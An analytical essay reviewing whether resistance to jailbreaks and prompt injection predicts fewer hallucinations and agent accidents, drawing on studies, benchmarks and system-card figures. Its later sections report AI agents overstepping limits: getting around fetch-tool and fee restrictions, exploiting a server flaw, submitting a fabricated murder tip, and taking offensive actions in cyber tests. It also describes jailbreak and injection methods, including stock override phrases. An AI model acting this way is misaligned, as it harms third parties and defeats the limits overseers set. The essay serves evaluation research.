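Jin and colleagues' experiments are more useful than their theory and don't depend on it. They tested two defences against jailbreaks and two methods for reducing hallucinations, each on both problems. One test was HallusionBench, a set of questions about pictures that models often misread. Another was FigStep, an attack that puts harmful instructions into a picture as text. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5.

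| Protection | Designed to reduce | Right answers on HallusionBench | Successful FigStep attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucinations | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Hallucinations | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

The two jailbreak defences raised the share of right answers by 12.8 and 10.6 percentage points. With MiniGPT-4, the gains were 15.2 and 13.4 points. These gains are much too big to be due to chance in a test of 500 questions. The methods for reducing hallucinations also stopped many attacks, about as many as the jailbreak defences did.

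But the jailbreak defences are only prompts, and they contain more than safety warnings. Goal Prioritization makes the model write down its thoughts before it answers. AdaShield-Static includes an instruction to examine the picture carefully. Either instruction could help the model with a misleading picture, even without any mention of safety. Jin and colleagues report no control prompt containing only "look carefully and think before you answer", so the gains may have little to do with resisting jailbreaks.

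The results in the other direction are open to a similar doubt. OPERA and VCD change how the model uses its attention. They might stop FigStep by making the model more sensible, or just by making it worse at following text in pictures. Testing the model on pictures that contain harmless instructions could help show which explanation is right.

It's also risky to generalise from two small models, because prompt-based defences don't always transfer between models, even when used to block jailbreaks as intended. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried having a model paraphrase each request before answering it. This cut the success rate of attacks from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The figures are rough, because the study used only 20 prompts per model and an automatic judge with known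 faults, but they give reason to repeat the test before relying on such a defence in a new model.

Even if we accept Jin and colleagues' results, they don't support inferring hallucination rates from attack scores. With AdaShield-Static, LLaVA-1.5 withstood 72% of FigStep attacks but still got 70% of the HallusionBench questions wrong. A buyer who chose among the four protected versions by jailbreak score would have picked the one with the fewest right answers. The same was true of MiniGPT-4, and it remained true with a second attack and a second set of questions. A developer could still reasonably try these defences in the hope of reducing both problems.

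### Comparing models

Two models can easily rank differently on the two measures even if over-compliance contributes to both failures. As a rough approximation, a model's hallucination rate is

$$h=g\,a,$$

where $g$ is the share of questions it can't answer correctly and $a$ is the share of those that it answers anyway. Suppose one model can't answer 40% of questions and guesses at half of them, which gives a hallucination rate of 20%. Another can't answer 10% and guesses every time, for a rate of 10%. The second model is more compliant, and perhaps easier to jailbreak, but it hallucinates half as often because it has learned more facts.

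Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on tests published with the model in June 2026, says that it was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6, although it did slightly worse when the attacker wrote the beginning of its reply or gave it harmful standing instructions. It also hallucinated markedly less. But Sonnet 5 improved on most of Anthropic's other measures of alignment too, so there's no particular reason to credit its resistance to attack for the drop in hallucinations.

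Claude Mythos 5.1 is a better example for those who believe in a shared cause. Anthropic found that when it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined fewer than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. For example, if the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a model that goes from 50 right and 10 wrong out of 100 to 56 right and 17 wrong falls from 40 to 39.

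Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than recent Claude models to say things it knew were false when instructed to, if it judged them fairly harmless. If over-compliance makes models guess, a model that guesses more should also be more obedient, as Mythos 5.1 was. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, and in Franco's jailbreak tests it complied with attacks more often than Fable 5 did, though the two faced different attacking models.

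A comparison of Fable with Mythos suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, explains that the difference in the previous version was a set of classifiers placed on top of the model.

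Someone who wants help with a cyberattack should therefore find Fable harder to break than Mythos. But the same model answers in both products when a user asks for an obscure composer's birthday, and that question should not trigger safeguards against cyberattacks. Fable can therefore resist more attacks and still make up just as many birthdays. Because no shared safeguard prevents both problems here, an evaluator who hopes to learn about hallucinations from a jailbreak test should at least switch such safeguards off.

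Comparing many models would be more informative than comparing pairs, but jailbreak rankings can be unreliable. Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open models and scored the replies with two automatic judges. One judge looked for stock refusal phrases, and the other was a language model that assessed the content.

Llama-3.1-8B was the easiest of the seven models to jailbreak according to the first judge, with an attack success rate of 40.8%, but the second hardest according to the second judge, at 18.4%. The first judge recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes, and it counted 49 of Llama's refusals as successful attacks because they used curly ones. The rank correlation between the two judges' results is about 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship, so a ranking of the models by hallucination rate couldn't agree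 closely with both.

Seven models are also too few to test this. A rank correlation among seven has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even the correlation of −0.64 that Niloy and Rahaman found between a model's size and its vulnerability to attack could easily have arisen by chance. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5.

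A study of language models would also have to account for general ability. If newer models know more facts and have also had more safety training, their hallucination and jailbreak scores will improve together even if neither affects the other. Ordinary accuracy explained a similar pattern among image classifiers. The study would therefore need to compare models that do about equally well on ordinary questions and check whether those that are harder to jailbreak still make up fewer answers.

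## Does it help if the attacker tries to cause false statements?

Some attackers try to make a model give false answers instead of harmful ones, so we should learn more about accidents from testing models against these attacks than from jailbreak tests.

To resemble an accident, though, the false statement has to be a mistake. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compared seven models on medical tasks and on requests to write disinformation. Two reasoning models did best at diagnosis and at analysing medical records, but all seven were vulnerable to the disinformation requests. A model that writes a false health leaflet on request has failed to refuse, so this is another kind of jailbreak. For the same reason, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, excluded prompts that tell the model to answer falsely. Tests come closest to accidents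 when the user appears to want the truth.

### Questions that a model got wrong

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, made a factual test harder by keeping only questions that some model had missed. The test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question unless at least one answer was wrong. On the finished test, GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong.

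This doesn't mean that GPT-4o gets 61% of ordinary questions wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people ask 100,000 ordinary questions, an older model gets 4,000 of them wrong, and those 4,000 become the test.

| | Wrong on the 4,000 test questions | Wrong on the other 96,000 | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,600 (40%) | 400 | 2,000 (2%) |
| Model B | 1,200 (30%) | 1,800 | 3,000 (3%) |

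Model B does better on the test but makes 50% more mistakes in ordinary use. This could easily happen if model A is an update of the older model and still has some of its weaknesses. Model B, from another company, has different weaknesses, which nobody picked questions to expose.

The test covers only 4% of ordinary questions, so a model that gets 40% of the test wrong could be wrong on 1.6% to 97.6% of ordinary questions. Narrowing that range requires testing the model on the questions the test left out, which are the ones the older model got right.

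Wei and colleagues checked whether their test was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used to choose the questions, got only 29% right, so the questions were hard for other models too. But it got 36% wrong, far fewer than GPT-4o. Much of that gap is due to guessing, since Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Some of it may be due to how the questions were chosen, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

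*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, shows how the choice of questions can change a model's score. After removing near-duplicates and questions with doubtful answers, the researchers had 1,073 questions left, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4. They then dropped 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement, and the same model's score fell to 55.6.

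Rankings can also reverse in practice. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They kept 437 questions after dropping those that GPT-3 consistently got right, then used that experience to write 380 more. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck.

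The researchers then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, and the larger models did better on these versions. Someone who used TruthfulQA to choose a model for ordinary trivia could therefore pick the wrong one. The scoring contributed to the reversal, since "no comment" counts as truthful and the smaller models gave less informative answers.

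The edited questions had the same form as the originals but no misconception, and the largest models answered most of them truthfully. This suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing, probably caused the false answers to the original questions. Paraphrasing the originals made little difference, which supports this conclusion. But Lin and colleagues warn that their questions didn't come from a deployed system, so the scores may overestimate or underestimate how truthful a model is in use.

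### The same question in other words

A model that knows an answer should give it however the user phrases the question. Attacks that only reword questions cover accidental errors better than most jailbreaks do, because an honest user might choose the same words. They also test the model's understanding of the question, which helps it avoid errors whether an attacker or an honest user chose the wording.

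Liang and colleagues started with 347 multiple-choice questions for which every model they planned to attack rated the right answer most likely. One language model proposed rewordings and another checked that the meaning was the same. The researchers kept the versions that made a chosen wrong answer more likely. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" could become "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

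The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 tries. The last column gives results for an older attack that adds gibberish.

| Model | Original question | Reworded question | Gibberish attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2 | 80.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 81.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 36.9 | 0.6 |

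The gibberish attack did worse than no attack. This is a clear sign of a weak search, because a competent attacker could always have left the question unchanged. An evaluator who relied on this attack would have found failures on fewer than 1% of Qwen's questions, whereas repeatedly asking the original questions produced failures on 10%.

That 10% isn't the chance that someone who asks once gets a wrong answer. If every question were equally likely to fail, the chance per try would be

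$$1-(1-0.102)^{1/30}\approx0.0036,$$

or about 0.4%. If the same few questions failed every time, it would be 10.2%. A user would notice the difference, but the figure for 30 tries is the same in both cases.

The successful rewordings were usually longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary, which gives developers an idea of what to fix. But some of them may have changed the question, and a model that correctly answers a slightly different question hasn't hallucinated. In a validation sample, one person agreed with only 77% of the checker's decisions that a rewording meant the same as the original, and another agreed with only 68%.

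In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) applied similar attacks to newer models that had to answer questions from a document. The attacker could reword the question but not change the document. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers that stuck to the document when the question had its original wording, and "overturned" is the percentage of those faithful answers that an attack based on SECA made unfaithful.

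| Model | General questions: faithful | General questions: overturned | Finance: faithful | Finance: overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 | 14 | 100 | 16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 100 | 22 | 98 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 24 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-chat | 100 | 10 | 96 | 16 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 100 | 40 | 98 | 51 |

All five models answered every general question correctly before the attack, which then overturned 10% to 40% of their answers, depending on the model. With only 100 questions each, their ordinary error rates could still differ by up to about three percentage points, but the attack results don't show which model makes fewer errors without an attack. On the finance questions, MiniMax M2.1 did as well as most of the others with the original wording but much worse under attack. Larger Llama models were generally more accurate on the original questions but weren't consistently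 harder to attack. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models, and left open whether the largest reasoning models fail in the same way.

Many of these failures weren't false statements. About 23% of the successful SECA-based attacks on the five models in the table made the model decline, hedge or claim it lacked information. Only 11% led to unsupported or invented content, while 29% led to faulty reasoning. An assistant that wrongly says a contract doesn't mention a deadline could do real harm, but one that says "I'm not sure" probably won't.

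A third set of questions came with deliberately false documents. The attack overturned 47% to 70% of the faithful answers to these questions, but a model that ignored the document and told the truth also counted as unfaithful. In the experiments on H-Neurons, adopting false information from the prompt counted as a failure. Two tests of "hallucination" can therefore define failure differently, and the same answer could pass one and fail the other.

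### A false detail in the question

Attackers can also put a falsehood in the prompt and see whether the model accepts it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 descriptions of patients, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave these to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. The models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

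A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. This is good evidence that the prompt weakens the effect of invented details. But every description contained one, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar test would have had a perfect score. A hospital would also need to try the prompt on descriptions of patients with rare but real diseases, to check that it doesn't make the model reject those.

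How often this happens by accident depends on how often honest users get such details wrong. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and found that only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in routine care. They judged the scenarios in the study by Omar and colleagues implausible because they relied on intentional misrepresentation, but accepted a study in which patients' questions about cancer contained false assumptions. False details can occur without an attacker, since patients have mistaken beliefs and a tired doctor can misremember the name of a test.

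In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something made up. Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to those 45 questions (26.7%) and in 5 of the 275 answers to the rest (1.8%). It made little difference whether the invented item was the subject of the question or a passing detail.

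The overall error rate was 13%, but that depends on the mix of questions. If only one in 100 questions in real use contained an invented detail, the same results would give a rate of about 2%, and most of the errors would come from ordinary questions. Preventing every error caused by invented details would then reduce the total by only about an eighth.

Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge that the scoring rules exaggerate the contrast. The most common serious error was describing a treatment protocol that doesn't exist, and the rules could record this only for questions with an invented detail. Any protocol a model made up in reply to an ordinary question wasn't counted, so the 1.8% may be too low.

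The ranking of the models also depended on which errors were counted. Claude Opus 4.5 had unsupported content in 73% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in all of them. Most of this content was citations that the researchers couldn't verify. The rates of errors that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16% across the five models, and no two models differed reliably, but the study was too small to rule out real differences of that size.

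### Attacking the model's confidence

Users can protect themselves from false answers by checking the ones a model says it is unsure about, but only if its stated confidence is reliable. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower that confidence by altering the question or the instructions. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5.

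One attack replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words or deleted words. On average across three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence, it lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by about 18 percentage points each. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right. Most of the defences tested didn't help, and some made things worse.

Averaging several answers didn't solve the problem either. On TruthfulQA questions, this method's average confidence for Llama-3-8B fell from 87.8% to 77.0% under the attack. Part of the drop may come from selection, because confidence varies between samples and the attacker keeps wordings that happen to score low.

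These attacks lower the model's confidence, but accidental errors do the most damage when its confidence is too high. Suppose an accountant checks every figure that the model gives with less than 80% confidence. If an attack lowers the model's confidence in a correct figure from 90% to 70%, the accountant wastes a few minutes checking it. If the model gives a wrong figure with 95% confidence, the accountant puts it in the tax return without checking it. A model that always reported 95% confidence would resist all of these attacks, but the accountant would never check its figures.

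Models were also usually overconfident without an attack. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models how confident they were in their SimpleQA answers, and the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' accuracy. The questions had been selected because such models got them wrong, so the gap may be a different size on ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer it gave 80 times out of 100 was right about 80% of the time.

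## Do agents that resist attackers make fewer mistakes on ordinary tasks?

A person can check a false statement before acting on it, but an agent that misunderstands a request may delete a folder before anyone notices. Someone whose agent withstands prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, would hope that it is also careful with ordinary requests.

### A planted instruction and an unclear one

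In a prompt injection attack, the user never asked for the planted instruction, and it arrives in material the agent was only supposed to read. Defences make use of both facts. Developers train models to ignore instructions they find in documents, and add classifiers that scan incoming text for phrases like "ignore all instructions".

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up the old files on a laptop. The only instruction comes from the user, so a scanner for injected instructions finds nothing, and a model that obeys only its user will go ahead. But the request doesn't define "old" or mention that one of the files is the only copy of a contract, so the agent has to guess which files to delete and could delete the contract. An injection test doesn't cover this accident, because it only measures how the agent responds to emails and web pages that the tester controls.

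Some cases fall between attacks and ordinary tasks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause, which may claim authority the user never gave. Neither version contains the stock phrases of an injection. The right response depends on whether the user allowed the agent to act or only to read. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier built to detect injections, scored 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

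An email saying "Sarah has approved this, so please send the figures today" might come from a fraudster, or from an honest colleague who wrongly believes that Sarah approved it. A test with such emails would therefore cover some accidents as well as attacks. But a defence may also perform differently on this test. SecAlign, which trains models to ignore injected instructions, made the agent more likely to send something when the user had authorised only reading.

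### Harmless requests that end in damage

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built a program called AutoElicit that searches for accidents of the clean-up kind. They started with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and small rewordings of the request that made them more likely. Other models scored the proposals and discarded the weak ones. This left 361 reworded requests, or *seeds*, which cost a few hundred dollars to produce.

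AutoElicit then gave each seed to an agent and had another model judge whether the agent had caused harm. If the agent hadn't, AutoElicit revised the seed's wording using a summary of what the agent did and tried again, up to ten times. Before each attempt, the judges checked that the request still sounded like one from a real user, had a safe interpretation and didn't ask for the harm.

In one example with no attacker, a user wants to set up an account with limited privileges on a server. Without being asked, the agent turns on password logins for every account, which makes the whole server easier to break into.

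The table gives the percentage of seeds that led to harm. The operating-system tasks use basic tools such as the file manager, and the other tasks involve several applications. Operator is an OpenAI agent.

| Agent | Operating-system seeds | Harmful | Multi-application seeds | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 109 | 72.5% | 194 | 60.8% |
| Operator | 136 | 81.6% | 171 | 67.8% |
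| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60 | 85.0% | 60 | 86.7% |

The judge rated the harm as high or critical for about 10% of Haiku's seeds and 15% of Opus's. The researchers tested Opus on a random sample of seeds and, unlike with Haiku, didn't first remove tasks that caused harm in their original wording, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean Opus is more dangerous.

Three researchers checked the judge's decisions by majority vote. They confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases they reviewed and 49 of 50 harmless ones. If they had confirmed the same share of harmful cases across all of Haiku's operating-system seeds, the rate would fall from 72.5% to about 58%. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers rejected a case if the judge had made a mistake at any stage, such as misreading the agent's reasoning.

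The judge did worse on some of the most serious cases. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the 30 operating-system seeds that had led Haiku to do the most harm. The judge found harm in 28, but people confirmed it in only 17. With the 30 worst multi-application seeds, people confirmed harm in 24 of the 27 cases where the judge found it.

Many of the rewordings also worked on agents they weren't designed for. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed requests to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests caused harm at least once. In one recurring pattern, a vague request to clean up led the agent to delete too much. The researchers conclude that today's agents don't reliably preserve data or limit the scope of their changes unless the user tells them to.

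These percentages measure how often AutoElicit's search could find a problem, so they don't show how often users will have one. Between 69% and 86% of the successes came only after AutoElicit had revised its first wording, so a user who happened to use that first wording would usually not have had a problem.

AutoElicit also deliberately leaves out many accidents. It counts harm only if the agent misunderstood what the user wanted and then worked towards the harmful result. If an agent understands that it should keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save", Jones and colleagues call that a general mistake and don't count it, even though the owner still loses the file. They expect more capable agents to make such mistakes less often.

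### What five clean runs can show

To show that the rewording caused the harm, the researchers ran each original task five times with Haiku and Operator. They kept only the tasks on which the agent did no harm, which they described as having a "0% baseline harm rate". But at 95% confidence, five harmless runs of a task are compatible with a harm rate as high as 45%.

A task that goes wrong one time in five would still pass this test about a third of the time. Some of AutoElicit's success could therefore have come from repetition, since it got up to ten tries at each seed. An agent that did harm on 10% of runs, whatever the wording, would have a 65% chance of doing harm at least once in ten runs.

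Haiku's results cover 58 of the 66 tasks and Operator's cover 56, which implies that eight tasks failed the test for Haiku and ten for Operator because the agent did harm at least once with the original wording. For Haiku, that is between 8 and 40 harmful runs out of 330, or 2.4% to 12%. Nobody was trying to cause harm in these runs, even through the wording, so the harm is closer to an ordinary accident than anything the search found.

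They also suggest that the wording matters a good deal. Operator did harm on 15% of the original tasks when each was run five times, but on 49% of the 117 confirmed rewordings when each was run only three times. The two sets weren't matched task by task, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much the wording matters.

### Clear instructions can go wrong too

Better-written requests would not prevent all such accidents. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) kept the wording of 40 OSWorld tasks but changed the computer, for example by adding conflicting files, extra user accounts and protected settings. These changes made an unsafe shortcut look reasonable but left a safe way to finish the task. *OSGuard* used only tasks that the agent could complete in their original form.

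The agent completed all 45 of the resulting tasks, but in 17 of them (37.8%) it broke a safety condition, for example by overwriting an unrelated file. A test that checked only task completion would have given it a perfect score. The researchers designed the shortcuts to be tempting, so the agent would probably break safety conditions less often on an ordinary computer.

They also tried a guardrail, a second model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. A guardrail could protect against both attacks and accidents, because deleting the wrong folder is just as harmful whether an attacker or a misunderstanding caused it. The best guardrail reduced unsafe completions only from 17 to 15, which could easily be chance, and safe completions stayed at 28. That guardrail had judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly in a separate test, but it did much worse on actions from the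 modified tasks.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures how agents cope with ordinary variation and faults, and explicitly leaves out attacks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and apply them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test.

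For robustness, the researchers compared an agent's success rate under changed conditions with its normal rate:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\,1\right).$$

In one condition, tools failed 20% of the time, with problems such as timeouts or rejected logins. In another, the tools' names and data formats changed. In a third, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request.

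Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or changed. They generally did worse when requests were paraphrased, and their scores varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool is a bigger problem than a different choice of words. This may be because a tool that times out usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas an agent that misreads a request gets no such warning. AutoElicit's results also suggest that the wording of requests is a weak spot.

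The agent with the higher robustness score isn't always the better one. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 75% scores 0.83, while one whose rate falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, even though the first still completes about twice as many tasks.

To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes give a score of 1, and four give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures predictability, not success. Scores were low across models, even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off wherever possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that handles a request properly in one test may therefore mishandle the same request later.

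The customer-service tasks show how an agent can resist pressure and still make mistakes. One of the four kinds of rule the agents had to follow was not to let customers talk them out of the airline's policy, which is fairly close to withstanding an attack. But the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an agent can do even if it turns down every customer who demands a forbidden refund.

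The newest models broke the fewest rules, but that doesn't show whether the models that resist attack best are also the most reliable. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one agent setup on each set of tasks, and used a language model to judge violations.

### Testing the same agents both ways

OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) is a good starting point for testing the ranking claim on agents. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan describe it as covering deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model itself, in an environment like OSWorld. An evaluator could rank agents by how well they resist prompt injection, then check whether ranking them by the model's own misbehaviour gives the same order. An overall score would be much less useful for this, because an agent could improve it by refusing more harmful requests.

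General ability complicates these rankings. *ChatInject* (2025) reports how many user tasks six open models completed with and without malicious text in the material they read. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% without an attack and between 22.9% and 52.4% with one, depending on the attack. Llama-4's completion rate fell less, partly because it completed relatively few tasks without an attack. Ranking the models by the size of this drop could therefore make a weak model look resistant. In the extreme case, an agent that can't use the email program can neither forward the inbox to a stranger nor answer its owner's email.

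Protection against accidents can also make attacks easier. An agent can avoid mistakes on a vague request by asking the user what they meant. *ASPI* (2026) compares agents that receive a complete request with agents that have to ask for a missing detail. After an agent asks, the benign and attacked versions of the conversation differ only in the attacker's text. The agents that asked for clarification were more vulnerable to injection. So of two otherwise similar agents, the one that checks before deleting files might do worse in an attack test.

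The comparison excludes runs in which the agent didn't ask, even after a reminder. In those runs, the agent would have had to guess, which is how the clean-up accident happens. The results therefore show a drawback of asking, but we can't tell from them whether agents that usually ask rank below agents that usually guess.

Claude Opus 4.6 did very well in one attack test but badly in a search for accidents. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an email assistant built on this model reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some posing as an administrator or inventing an emergency, and none got the secret. When Jones and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 their most harmful seeds, it did harm on 80% of the operating-system seeds and 70% of the multi-application seeds. These are the rates after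 a preliminary check by people.

The two percentages aren't comparable, because one test used the worst seeds available and the other had conditions that favoured the defence. In the second test, the assistant had instructions not to reply to emails and separate rules against revealing that particular file. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the target of a security exercise. Still, anyone who concluded from the 6,000 failed attacks that the model would be careful with ordinary requests would have been badly wrong about requests like those seeds.

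The defence succeeded, but the flood of messages triggered Google's fraud detection, and the assistant lost its email account for three days. The challenge's results didn't include this outage, which might be worse than a leaked file for someone who relies on an assistant to answer customers.

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models take fewer destructive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the failure rate in one test was 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In a harder version, where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's turn, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. A model that seldom starts a destructive course of action may therefore still continue one fairly often.

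Irarrázaval notes that Anthropic also trains its models specifically to resist prompt injection, so newer models may do better on both measures for separate reasons. Comparisons between jailbreaks and hallucinations have the same problem.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Some harmful actions have no outside attacker but don't look like ordinary mistakes either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of case in which Claude

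- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee
- used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In the case that attracted the most attention, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account. The site's records marked it as spam,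 and no one forwarded it to the police, who learned of it almost 12 weeks later when Anthropic told them.

"Accident" fits this case well, because nobody wanted a false tip and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model had to get past a barrier to send one. It resembles the clean-up problem, since a model told to try out tasks on random pages isn't told that some forms go to real detectives. A test for planted instructions wouldn't have predicted the false tip, because it could happen on a page that contained none.

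The word fits less well when the agent gets around a restriction, as it did with the token or fee and with the URL shorteners. Anthropic calls this "persistence", according to Fortune, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic says most of the reported cases are of this kind. They are accidental in the sense that no person was trying to cause them. But getting past a limit with a shortened web address takes some skill and serves a purpose. This puts these cases closer to the malign failures that worried early alignment researchers, in which a system stays competent but does something nobody intended, although here the agent was still working on its assigned task.

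These failures need different fixes. A clearer instruction might have prevented the false tip. In the other cases, the agent got around a limit someone had already set, so the limit itself needs to be stronger. An attack test can help with that if it targets the limit instead of the model's willingness to obey strangers. For example, a security tester who tried to get past the fetch tool with shortened addresses would have found the same gap Claude did, and fixing it would stop both an intruder and a persistent agent.

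More serious cases occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

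In September, Anthropic assessed other incidents during cybersecurity tests and reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. The company thought this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. The October cases are much less severe, but some occurred during Anthropic's internal use of the model, so a milder tendency to overstep limits also appears outside tests.

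Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent without a connection can't send a false tip, whatever might have led it to try. But customers who want an agent to book a flight or fill in a form must leave it connected.

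## Can a search for failures tell us how often accidents will happen?

A search for failures can't by itself show an operator how often a connected agent will do harm, even if the search is limited to realistic requests, as AutoElicit was. A random sample of ordinary use gives the right rate on average, but by the rule of three, ruling out rare failures can take millions of runs.

Evaluators can sometimes combine the two approaches by searching for failures and then correcting for how much the search exaggerated their frequency. They need to know how much more often the search produced each situation than real use would.

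### Hunting for bugs or sampling real use

Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of testing a program. In debug testing, testers look for bugs where they expect to find them. In operational testing, they run the program on inputs drawn with the same frequencies as in real use. Either way, programmers fix every bug that turns up.

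Suppose bug $i$ causes a failure in a share $q_i$ of ordinary runs, and a debug test triggers it with probability $d_i$. After $T$ tests, the program's expected failure rate in use is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T\ \text{(debug)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T\ \text{(operational)}.$$

If a program has only one bug, the better testing method is the one more likely to trigger it. But when there are several, debug testers can find far more bugs and still deliver a less reliable program, a result Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

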